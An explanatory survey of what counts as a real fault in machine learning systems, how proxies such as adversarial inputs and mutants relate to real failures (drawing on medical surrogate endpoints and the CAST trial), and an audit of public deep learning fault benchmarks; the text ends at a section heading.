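# Real faults and adversarial proxies in the evaluation of machine learning systems

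## What counts as a real fault in a machine learning system?

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes partly from examples. Programmers write the code that sets up a model and trains it. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Image classifiers, driver-assistance systems and chatbots all work this way, and all sometimes go wrong. Since about 2017, software engineers have produced many techniques for testing such systems, locating what is wrong in them and repairing it.

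Anyone who proposes a technique for finding faults in machine learning systems should show that it finds the faults that occur in practice. This requires known real faults, and few are public. So researchers often measure proxies instead, because they are easier to get. For example, they inject faults, craft inputs to mislead a model, or count how many hostile prompts draw a forbidden answer from a language model. Some of these proxies may be good, but nobody can check a proxy against real faults without first deciding what a real fault is, and papers use the word "fault" for at least five different things.

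### From a typing slip to harm

Ordinary software engineering has fairly settled terms for how things go wrong. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes these terms from a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issues jointly with two other bodies. An error is a human action, or a state of the system, that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form that an error takes in the software. A failure is the system's inability to perform a required function within specified limits, and it can occur when the running program reaches a fault.

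Suppose a railway offers half-price travel to passengers aged 65 and over, but a programmer writes "over 65". The programmer's slip is the error, and the wrong comparison in the code is the fault. The fault may have no effect for weeks, until a passenger aged exactly 65 buys a ticket. The program then charges her the full fare, which is a failure, and the money she loses is the harm. The same thing will happen to every 65-year-old until someone changes the code, which is why engineers call software failures systematic. Khlaaf stresses that hardware is different because its parts also fail at random, at measurable rates.

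A trained model adds steps between a fault in the code and the failure it causes. A developer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, was training a network to recognise handwritten digits and got 10% accuracy, about what random guessing among ten digits would achieve. The accepted answer pointed to a likely typo. The developer had rescaled the training labels (the numbers giving the digit in each image) instead of the test images. Correcting this raised the accuracy to 95%. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, an audit of fault collections.

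Here too the error is a typing mistake and the fault is in one line of code. That line spoiled the training labels, and it is not used when the system reads a digit. Training ran without crashing but produced useless weights. One plausible cause is rescaling, which for an image usually means dividing its brightness values by 255. Dividing a label of 7 by 255 gives about 0.027, which is not a digit, and if the code then drops the fraction, every training image is labelled "zero". A network that has learned to output "zero" for every image is right about one time in ten.

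A misprediction is a wrong output on a single input. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, so a model with 10% accuracy makes about 9,000 mispredictions. If fixing one fault raises accuracy to 95%, only about 500 remain, so that fault caused nearly all of them.

A failure is an observed departure from what the system's owners required, so not every misprediction is a failure. A digit classifier can't reasonably be required to be right every time. One misread digit may be within limits, but 9,000 are not. Those errors could have caused harm if, for instance, a bank had used the classifier to read cheques and had not checked the results. The developer saw the score and asked for help, so as far as anyone knows no harm followed.

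A system can also cause harm without failing. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for judging safety by whether a system does what its makers intend, because the intended behaviour may itself hurt people. For example, a classifier that helps a stalker by reading licence plates without error has no fault in the engineering sense.

### Who says what the right output is

Judging an output wrong requires an oracle, which is a source of the correct output for each input. Software engineers call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. For a program that calculates railway fares, the railway's fare rule is the oracle. No comparable rule determines which arrangements of ink make a 7, so people label the images, and the labels serve as the oracle.

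Liem and Panichella (2020) point out in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* that in this kind of learning the oracle has to exist before the system does, because the same dataset supplies both the training examples and the answers for grading. In the digit case, the developer noticed a problem because the typo had damaged the training labels but not the test labels. If it had changed all the labels in both sets to zero, a network that always output "zero" would have scored 100%.

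Machine learning researchers call dataset labels "ground truth", but the labels are not always reliable. Liem and Panichella ran four well-known image classifiers on 50,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. For 2,269 photographs (4.5%), none of the four networks had the official label among its five most probable answers. Some of these were surely mispredictions, but others were not. All four networks classified one picture as a baseball with full confidence, although its label was "bucket". A photograph of a kneepad had become a blank white patch because the standard preparation step had cropped the kneepad out. Across the four networks, the most frequent confusion was between "laptop" and "notebook". Liem and Panichella do not think such cases are necessarily a problem for an academic benchmark. For safety-critical uses such as self-driving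 cars, though, they argue that a system with a perfect score on this test should not exist, because it would treat ambiguous pictures as unambiguous.

As ground truth, a method for testing models needs independently established facts about which faults a system has or which failures occurred. Labels do not supply these facts, and researchers have sometimes used assumptions instead. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) re-examined a coverage criterion, a measure of how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of tests exercises. Its proposers had ranked test sets by how diverse they took them to be, and judged criteria by whether they reproduced that ranking. Kim and colleagues object that coverage is not the same as diversity, so the ranking was not a safe standard.

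### Mispredictions that nobody coded

After the correction, the digit classifier still got about one image in twenty wrong, although no known typo remained. Such errors are normal. A model generalises from a limited number of examples, and some handwriting will resemble none of them. Some digits are ambiguous even to people, the network may be too small, or a label may be wrong. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts this with conventional programs, where any gap between actual and expected output indicates a bug. It treats a misclassification as a failure that need not imply a bug, because no trained model can guarantee complete accuracy.

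The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards in vehicles whose electronics are free of the faults that an older standard, ISO 26262, covers. It names machine learning as an area where such hazards matter. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which ISO defines as a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability that, when activated by a "triggering condition", contributes to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with foreseeable misuse.

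ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the system's low perception accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign on that road led to the mistake. Harm occurs only if the scene makes it possible, such as when a car is following too closely, and nobody can regain control in time. For the digit classifier, the equivalent might be a 7 with a bar through its stem, if the training images contained hardly any.

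ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because they call for different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) lists the extra work of keeping two frameworks consistent as a drawback of that choice. The distinction also looks less clear once a case is traced to its cause. In an example from *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), an automated car cannot predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden from view. The specification had never mentioned hidden areas, and part of the remedy is to require training data in which such areas are labelled, so the insufficiency looks much like somebody's omission.

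Jahangirova and colleagues combine the two ideas by saying that a fault exists when a component is functionally insufficient for its task and the root cause is a human error in development or training. Under that definition, the barred 7 counts as a fault only if someone should have thought to collect barred 7s, and two careful people could disagree about that.

### One classifier, many counts

The narrowest meaning of "fault" in the literature is a developer's mistake. *TopoMap* (2025) repeats a definition from an earlier taxonomy of deep learning faults, in which a component performs inadequately because a person made a mistake in developing or training it. Under this definition, the Stack Overflow case is one fault. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) and *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) instead list three: wrong preprocessing,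 wrong activation function and wrong batch size. Both took the case from a benchmark whose repaired version also changes the activation functions (the formulas that shape each layer's output) and the batch size (the number of examples per training step). The accepted answer mentions neither change. A tool that flagged the batch size could therefore be credited with locating a fault that the developer never reported. The number of faults also depends on how a study treats cases with several defects. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) counts each distinct defect separately.

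Other researchers start from the outputs and count groups of mispredictions that seem to share a cause. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) took the images that a LeNet-5 digit network got wrong (1,215 of the 10,000 MNIST test images and 8,055 training images) and grouped them by similarity into 85 "faults". This count is more informative than a raw total of errors, but each group does not necessarily have a separate cause. LeNet-5 normally gets about 99% of the MNIST test images right, but this network got only 87.85% right, so one weakness in its training set-up could have caused many of the 85. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) uses a cruder grouping, in which each pair of true and predicted labels is a fault type, such as a 7 that the model reads as a 1. With ten digits, this method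 can find at most 90 fault types, however many causes there are.

Many studies count every misprediction without grouping them. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) call this a highly misleading way to compare testing techniques, since a test set can expose many failures that all come from a few faults. Yet one of their own formulas uses "FaultyInputs" for the number of training images that the model gets wrong.

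In studies that test a model with adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately crafted or altered to make it err, each successful input also counts as a fault. People who keep records of AI systems in use instead count incidents, which are events in which a deployed system caused or nearly caused harm.

The table applies these meanings to the Stack Overflow classifier, assuming that it is tested on the 10,000 MNIST test images and that the network output "zero" for every image before the correction.

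| What counts as a fault | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's mistake | 1 (3 in the benchmark version) | none known |
| Group of similar mispredictions | no estimate | no estimate |
| Pair of true and predicted digit | 9 | up to 90 |
| Any misprediction | about 9,000 | about 500 |
| Adversarial input that succeeds | probably few or none | thousands, if anyone tries |
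| Harmful event in use | none known | none known |

The repair made the classifier worse by two of these measures. For judging a test method, the most useful definition of a fault is a root cause, meaning wrong code, data, configuration or learned behaviour inside the system that can make it fail. When a developer removes a root cause, many failures disappear with it. Under this definition, mispredictions and incidents are evidence of faults, but the number of faults behind them still has to be determined.

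### How to make an adversarial input

Natural inputs, such as the digits in MNIST, are those that arose without anyone trying to make the model err. An attacker can turn one into an adversarial input with the same tools used to train the model. Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label, and on the gradient of that loss, which shows how a small change to each weight would change the loss. The training program uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient for the image's pixels, and adjusts the pixels slightly so that the loss rises.

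The most common recipe is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Take an image of a 7, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and decide that no pixel may end up more than, say, 0.3 from its original value. Then repeat the following step a few dozen times:

*new image = clip( image + α × sign(gradient of the loss) )*

Each pixel moves by a small amount α, perhaps 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Clipping then brings back any pixel that has moved past the limit or out of the valid brightness range. The model may now output "1" for an image that anyone would still read as a 7. The fast gradient sign method, one of the two attacks in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, takes a single larger step instead.

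Adversarial inputs appeal to researchers because they are quick to make and, above all, need no manual labelling. Every image that a model gets right can be turned into one or more adversarial inputs, each taking seconds of computing. Natural test images need people to label them, sometimes specialists, but a slightly speckled 7 is still a 7 and keeps the label of the original image. This avoids the oracle problem, provided that the limit on the changes is tight enough to preserve the digit. However, Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe most such inputs as unrealistic, and better suited to studying a model's robustness than its accuracy.

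The method also explains the odd entry in the table. An attack succeeds when it turns a right output into a wrong one. A network that outputs "zero" for every image is right only on images of zeros, and small changes to the pixels are unlikely to change its output, so almost no attacks succeed. The corrected network responds to what is in the image, which an attacker can exploit. Counting successful attacks would therefore lead someone to prefer the version with the typo over the corrected one.

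## How can one check that a proxy stands in for real failures?

A proxy can favour the worse model, as when a count of successful attacks favours the digit classifier with the typo. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the proxy. A bank choosing software to read handwritten digits on cheques, for example, might measure each candidate model's adversarial error, the share of deliberately altered digits that the model misreads. The bank would rather know the field failure rate, the number of cheques in every 10,000 that the model will misread in ordinary use.

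### Predicting, ranking and discovering

The bank might want to predict the field failure rate from the adversarial error. An adversarial error of 40% does not mean that the model will misread 40% of cheques in the field, so the bank needs to know how the two rates are related. It can learn this only from models for which someone has measured both. Calculating the field failure rate requires counting the cheques that the model read correctly as well as those it misread.

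Ranking the models requires less accuracy than estimating their failure rates. The estimates can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, as long as the model with the lowest adversarial error also misreads the fewest cheques. To trust the ranking, the bank needs field failure rates for earlier models that differed from one another in the same ways as the candidates do. If the earlier models differed only in size, and the candidates differ in how they were trained, the earlier agreement between adversarial error and field failures may not carry over. Researchers who rank test methods face the same problem, except that they use the number of real faults found instead of the failure rate.

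The bank might instead use altered digits to discover kinds of failure. For example, changing a few pixels might show that a model reads a 4 with a nearly closed top as a 9. This is useful even if nobody knows how often the error will occur, provided that someone then finds ordinary handwriting that causes it. Kinds of failure that an attack misses are harder to notice. An attack limited to slight changes in brightness will not draw a bar through a 7, so a model that reads the altered digits correctly may still misread every barred 7.

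### A criterion from medicine

Drug trials have the same difficulty. The outcome that matters may be death, but a trial that counts deaths can take years and thousands of patients. Investigators therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which responds sooner. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) sets out the criteria a measurement must meet to count as a surrogate endpoint.

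Write *T* for the true endpoint, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment a patient receives. The expression *f(S | Z)* means the distribution of the surrogate among patients on treatment *Z*. In the notation of Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Prentice's definition is:

*f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)*

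That is, the treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate exactly when they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. To make this checkable, Prentice proposed two conditions:

*f(T | S) ≠ f(T)*

*f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)*

The first condition requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, which is usually easy to show. The second is much harder to meet, because once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurements, learning which treatment the patient received must not change the forecast of the outcome. When the surrogate is binary, meeting both conditions satisfies the definition.

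The definition includes *Z*, so a measurement can be a surrogate only for a particular *Z*. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a surrogate when comparing drugs for high blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, even though both kinds of drug aim to prevent heart disease.

### The heart drugs that worked on the proxy

In August 1989, a trial of heart drugs showed that a plausible surrogate can fail badly. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent premature heartbeats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that such irregular rhythms were associated with an almost fourfold risk of death from cardiac causes. Three drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients who had severe symptoms or were in danger of death. More than 200,000 Americans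 a year came to take them, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

Doctors had an understandable reason to expect the drugs to reduce deaths. Suppose that 4% of patients with the extra beats die within a year, against 1% of patients without them, and that half of untreated patients have them. The untreated death rate is then 2.5%, and a drug that suppresses the beats in everyone should lower it to 1%. This arithmetic is correct if Prentice's lower condition holds, because a patient's risk of death then depends only on their heartbeat, regardless of how it became regular.

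The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them, one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to receive either that drug or a placebo in the main comparison, so everyone who got a drug had already responded to it as the theory required. *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

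Extra heartbeats predicted death well enough among untreated patients but did not predict how the drugs would affect mortality, presumably because the drugs also harmed patients in some way that did not show up in a count of extra beats. Fleming and DeMets consider such unintended effects the most important reason surrogates fail, though they concede that they can only speculate about the mechanism in each case. They conclude that a measure that correlates with an outcome is not necessarily a valid surrogate for it.

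Lower cholesterol has predicted fewer deaths for some treatments but not for others. In 50 trials of diets and various drugs that Fleming and DeMets cite, treatment lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, a newer drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

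Fleming and DeMets still recommend surrogates for early trials, where the question is whether a drug does anything in the body and deserves a larger study. The CAST drugs would rightly have passed such a trial, since they suppressed the extra heartbeats.

### Too strict for a single trial

Many statisticians objected that hardly anything could meet Prentice's criterion. Prentice was already "somewhat pessimistic" about it, since the surrogate must have the same relationship to the true endpoint under every treatment compared. Buyse and Molenberghs add that one of its conditions, that treatment has *no* remaining effect once the surrogate is known, is logically difficult to verify, because a statistical test can fail to find an effect without showing that there is none.

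Their own data illustrate this. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, they asked whether losing two lines on a reading chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. Interferon was harmful. Within the year, 54% of patients on it lost three lines, against 38% on placebo. Prentice's condition requires that patients who had *not* lost two lines by six months do equally well afterwards in both groups. But 9 of 40 such patients on interferon (22.5%) went on to lose three lines, against 9 of 65 on placebo (13.8%). With so few patients, chance could easily produce that gap. If the gap is real, the six-month measurement misses part of the harm.

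Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, check a surrogate across many trials instead of one. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true endpoint on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true endpoint, and nobody has to prove that any quantity is exactly zero. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that statisticians now report two measures of fit, one across individual patients and one across trials. They also describe the "surrogate threshold effect", the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can conclude that the treatment also improves the true endpoint.

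The two measures can give different results. Patients with more extra heartbeats die more often, so a surrogate like this can look good across patients and still fail across trials. A surrogate can also be valid for one endpoint and poor for another. According to *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* (2023), in trials of chemotherapy and targeted drugs, the effect on tumour shrinkage often tracks the effect on how long patients live without their cancer progressing. The link between the effect on shrinkage and how long patients live overall is usually weak or moderate.

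This is a more practical standard than Prentice's, but it needs many trials that measured both endpoints. Even then, a line fitted to familiar treatments may not hold for a new kind of treatment. Medicine often uses surrogates without such evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) reviewed 18 appraisals of cancer treatments by NICE, the British body that assesses whether treatments are worth paying for. Of the 37 surrogates these appraisals relied on, 11 had support from randomised trials. The appraisals cited clinical opinion for 12 others and gave no evidence for seven.

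In machine learning, the equivalent of a trial is to change a model, for example with new training data or a new training method, and measure the proxy and the field failure rate before and after. Few such paired measurements are public. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the idea of surrogate endpoints to the separate debate over attack success rates for language models, and asks that a proxy predict the real outcome in the target population. CAST suggests that this requirement is too weak, because extra heartbeats predicted deaths among heart patients until doctors started treating the extra heartbeats.

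### Do artificial faults behave like real ones in ordinary software?

By the 1970s, software engineers faced a similar problem. They wanted to know whether a set of tests would catch the faults in a program, but didn't know what those faults were. So they made mutants, which are copies of the program that each contain a small artificial fault. A tool might change "65 or over" in the railway's fare program to "over 65", which happens to be the real fault in that example. Tests with passengers aged 30 and 70 would miss this mutant, but a test with a passenger aged exactly 65 would catch it. The share of mutants that a set of tests catches is its mutation score.

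Most real faults are more complicated than one wrong comparison. In 1978 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward argued that this need not matter, because of what they called the coupling effect. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* quotes their claim that tests which distinguish a correct program from all versions with simple errors are so sensitive that they also catch more complex errors. Experiments can test this claim about how programs behave. Neural networks need separate experiments, since training the same network twice can give different results.

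Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, ran the largest such experiment up to that time. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines of code, and found 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They discarded changes that would not compile, changes whose fault no test could reproduce, and changes they could not separate from unrelated ones, which left 357 faults. For each fault, they had two versions of the program that differed only in the fix.

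Just and colleagues then built pairs of test sets from the developers' tests. The two sets in each pair differed only in one new or improved test that exposed the real fault. If the fault is coupled to mutants, the set with that test should also catch more mutants. They generated 230,000 mutants and found that 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one.

Part of this agreement is trivial, because a test that runs lines of code no other test reaches will catch mutants there simply by running those lines. In the 222 pairs where the extra test ran new code, it caught 28 more mutants on average, and the mutation score rose in 94% of pairs. In the 258 pairs where it ran no new code, it caught only two more on average, and the score rose in 59%.

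For the other 27% of faults (95), the tests that exposed them caught no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined each of these faults by hand and judged that better versions of existing mutation rules would have covered 25 and new rules another seven. For the remaining 63, more than one in six of all the faults, they could think of no suitable rule. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. In another, a line of code multiplied two numbers to check whether either was zero. The product of two large whole numbers can be too big to store in full, and the part the computer keeps can be zero even when neither number is.

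In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter standard to an enlarged collection of Java faults. They counted a fault as matched only if some mutant failed exactly the same tests. The best of four tools matched 76% of the faults. The worst matched 10%, although it had been trained on about 787,000 real bug fixes to write authentic-looking faults. It also produced far fewer mutants than the others, which must account for some of the gap. Still, the researchers found that how closely a mutant's code resembled a real fault was a poor predictor of whether it behaved like that fault.

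There is fairly strong evidence from Java that mutants are good enough for ranking sets of tests. Just and colleagues automatically generated 35,141 sets of tests. For 194 faults, some sets caught the fault and others missed it. For 182 of these faults, the sets that caught it had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both sets ran.

Using the mutation score to trim a set of tests is riskier, because some tools remove any test whose loss leaves the score unchanged. In 118 of the 480 pairs, the test that exposed a real fault had not raised the score, so such a tool could remove it. Mutants are also a poor way to find faulty algorithms, and the number of mutants cannot be used to estimate how many real faults a program contains. The 357 faults do not represent every kind of bug, because they include only those that developers had found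 and fixed and that an automated test could reproduce.

### When someone trains against the proxy

Suppose the bank has field results for three digit readers, A, B and C. Some misread cheques are smudged, and others have handwriting unlike anything in the training images. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Adversarial error | Misread per 10,000: smudges | Misread per 10,000: unfamiliar handwriting | Misread per 10,000: total |
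|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 60% | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| C | 40% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| C, retrained | 12% | 3 | 42 | 45 |

Across models A, B and C, adversarial error is a perfect proxy for misread cheques. Each fall of 20 percentage points in adversarial error goes with ten fewer misread cheques, so the correlation is exactly 1. B's training data had more varied handwriting than A's, and C's was more varied than B's. The added variety made the models better at everything, including resisting attacks.

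The makers of C now learn that the bank will choose by adversarial error, so they train on digits altered with the bank's attack. To keep training affordable, they drop half of the handwriting they had collected. Adversarial error falls to 12%. The bank's earlier results would predict 16 misread cheques per 10,000 at that level, but the retrained model misreads 45. It handles smudges better than C did, but it has seen too few styles of handwriting. Of the four models, it has the lowest adversarial error but only the third-lowest rate of misread cheques. The correlation between the two measures across all four models is about 0.3.

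In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law now usually takes the form that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the bank's case, varied handwriting had been lowering both numbers. The makers of C found a way to lower adversarial error without varied handwriting, so the two numbers no longer fell together. Prentice's lower condition fails here, as in CAST, because it now matters how a model reached its adversarial error.

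Goodhart's law is a tendency, so making a measure a target does not always ruin it. If the makers of C had responded by collecting even more handwriting, both numbers would probably have kept falling. The attack also remains useful for discovery, since it still finds digits that a smudge could turn into something else. But the bank could not have predicted the reversal from A, B and C, because nobody had trained them against the attack. It needed field results from at least a few models trained against it. Without those, it could have kept the attack secret from the makers.

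## How real are the public collections of developers' faults?

Researchers need real faults to check a proxy. Those who study Java programs have had a public collection since 2014, when the 357 faults from the experiment with mutants were released as Defects4J. It has since grown to 835 faults from 17 projects. According to *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), one of many studies that rely on it, each record contains the faulty version of the program, the version a developer repaired, and the developers' own tests. Both versions come from the project's history, so researchers don't have to guess what the programmer wrote or how they fixed it.

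A comparable record for a neural network is harder to compile, because the network's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. Jahangirova and colleagues looked for collections of deep learning faults that gave the source of each fault along with the faulty and repaired code, and found five they could use.

| Collection | Published | Faults from GitHub | Faults from Stack Overflow | Purpose |
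|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 2018 | 75 | 76 | Studying how TensorFlow programs go wrong |
| DeepLocalize | 2021 | 11 | 30 | Evaluating a tool that locates faults |
| SFData | 2021 | 0 | 146 | Evaluating a tool that repairs tensor-shape faults |
| DeepFD | 2022 | 5 | 47 | Evaluating a tool that locates faults |
| Defects4ML | 2023 | 62 | 38 | Giving other researchers a common collection |

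GitHub is a site where programmers publish code and its history of changes. TensorFlow is a software library for building neural networks, and many people use it through a simpler library called Keras. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and a tensor-shape fault occurs when one part of a network passes on a grid whose dimensions the next part can't accept.

The five collections list 490 faults, but fewer than 490 are distinct. Of DeepFD's 52 faults, 34 come from posts and code changes that DeepLocalize had already used, although the DeepFD team rebuilt the programs itself. Three of the five teams also had their own tool to evaluate, which gave them a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to favour faults that their tool handles well.

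In a separate project, *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova and colleagues (2020) catalogued types of fault without trying to reproduce them. They read 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and interviewed 20 developers. They sorted the faults into 92 types under five headings, then surveyed another 21 developers to validate the result. Many of the types came up only in the interviews. The list can't be used to test a tool, but it shows how much a collection of faults leaves out.

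### Comparing the copies with the originals

Jahangirova and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the taxonomy, went back to the post or code change behind each of the 490 faults. They set 185 aside, including 75 GitHub faults for which TFBugs2018 gave no links. Many other entries were "how to" questions or had nothing to do with deep learning. In seven Defects4ML entries, the "faulty" and "repaired" programs were identical or differed only in trivial details such as variable names. This left 305 faults, which they checked against four conditions.

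They required the faulty code to match the code in the source. One DeepFD entry is a different program from the developer's. Its network has 3,557 outputs instead of nine, reads a different input column, and uses a different loss function.

The repair also had to match the one in the source. The digit classifier with the typo fails this requirement because DeepFD's repair makes extra changes. One of them gives the last layer a sigmoid function, which normally suits yes-or-no questions and not a choice among ten digits, so a reviewer might well report that change as a fault.

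The training data had to be the data that the source mentions. A developer working with a file on the toxicity of phenols complained in a post that a network predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative. The cause was the ReLU activation function in the last layer, which turns every negative number into zero. Instead of the toxicity file, DeepLocalize used the column of right answers that the developer had pasted into the post as an illustration. It cut that column into eight columns and trained the network on them.

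Finally, the data had to be realistic, meaning an established dataset or one collected or generated by a sound procedure. A developer who wanted to classify MNIST digits had posted code that trained on 10,000 identical rows of ones, labelled "true", and 10,000 identical rows of zeros, labelled "false", and DeepFD reproduces this exactly.

| Collection | Faults checked | Faulty code matches | Repair matches | Data match | Data realistic | All four |
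|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 11 |
| SFData | 142 | 50 | 114 | 102 | 23 | 1 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 14 | 14 | 29 | 22 | 2 |
| Defects4ML | 68 | 58 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 29 |
| Total | 305 | 161 | 222 | 219 | 130 | 47 |

Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. SFData lowers the figure because it supplies nearly half of the faults but only one that passes. Without SFData, still only 46 of 163 (28%) pass.

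Some of the mismatches could mislead anyone evaluating a tool. In several DeepFD entries, the faulty version trains on 20% less data than the developer used and the repaired version restores the missing data, so these entries contain a second fault that no developer reported. DeepLocalize has 17 repairs that don't match their source. About a third of these appear in no answer or code change, so its makers must have invented them.

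### Running the faults again

A fault that matches its source is of little use if it no longer appears when the program runs. Jahangirova and colleagues waived the two data conditions for SFData, which raised the number of faults they tried to reproduce from 47 to 90, and SFData's share from one to 44. A tensor-shape fault crashes the program whatever numbers the tensor contains, so random numbers reveal it as well as photographs do.

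Because training results vary, they ran each faulty and each repaired version 20 times. If the reported symptom was a crash, the faulty version had to crash and the repaired version had to finish every time. If the symptom was poor performance, the worst run of the repaired version had to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one, and the improvement had to be statistically significant.

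They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults (54%), and 46 of these behaved the same way in all 20 runs. Outdated versions of Python and TensorFlow accounted for 19 of the 41 they could not reproduce. A fault from 2017 is still real if nobody can install the software any more, but it can't be used to test a new tool.

Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bugs in machine learning-based systems*, describe all 100 faults in Defects4ML as completely reproducible, and they recorded the software versions that each one needs. Jahangirova and colleagues used those versions and reproduced 12 of the 29 faults they tried. Four pairs of programs stopped with errors, and two needed a version of TensorFlow that the researchers could not install. In nine cases the repair made no statistically significant difference, and in two it made the model worse. Some of this disagreement may be due to different standards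 of proof, because a repair that seems to help in one training run can easily look like noise after 20.

The 54% figure also needs careful interpretation, because 29 of the 49 reproduced faults are SFData's tensor-shape faults. The other four collections contributed 46 faults to this stage, all of which had met the four conditions. Twenty of them could be reproduced, 17 with stable results. Including SFData's one fully matching fault, at most 21 of the 490 listed faults match their source in every respect and still behave as reported.

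### Is a fault unreal because someone changed its data?

Missing data can explain only a minority of the failures behind the 15.4%. Stack Overflow posts often leave out what the data were, so anyone who wants a program that runs has to substitute something. But 178 of the 305 faults fail on the code or the repair alone. If nobody checked the data, 127 (41.6%) would pass, and most of the collections' faults would still differ from what developers reported.

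Whether substituted data matter depends on the fault. ReLU in the last layer prevents negative predictions on any dataset, so the phenol network's root cause remained even with DeepLocalize's strange replacement data. But a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) that ruins training on one dataset may work on another, so replacing the data may remove the fault.

The effect of replacing the training data also depends on the fault-finding tool. NeuraLint applies 23 rules to a network's code without training it, so different training values should hardly affect its results. DeepFD trains the faulty network 20 times and bases its diagnosis on 160 measurements of how training went, and replacing the data may change all of them.

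The waiver for SFData follows this reasoning, but Jahangirova and colleagues applied it only to that collection, and to all of it. Faults in other collections still had to meet the data conditions, even if they would have appeared with any data. The rule for code is also strict, since any change to a setting that affects training counted as a mismatch, even one unrelated to the fault. This is probably why only 35% of SFData's faulty programs match their source. Its makers wanted to reproduce shape errors and paid little attention to the other settings. The rules are lenient in other respects. If a Stack Overflow answer was vague, for example advising a change to the learning rate without giving a value, any new value counted as a match.

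The requirement for realistic data seems to concern how much a fault shows about what goes wrong in systems that people use, rather than whether the fault is real. The developer with the rows of ones and zeros did write that program and need help with it, so the fault is as real in origin as any in Defects4J. It shows little about systems in use, but a collection could record that separately instead of treating the fault as unreal.

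The judgements are also hard to make consistently. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, the same five researchers used nine DeepFD faults that had passed an earlier check, which compared the model, data and repair with the source. The audit now uses two of those nine, the digit typo and the rows of ones and zeros, as examples of what a real fault should not look like.

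So 15.4% is best read as the share of faithful copies. The share of entries that preserve the actual root cause of some developer's fault must be higher, but nobody has measured it. 15.4% is the safer assumption for an evaluation that depends on how training unfolds.

### Mostly beginners' problems with small datasets

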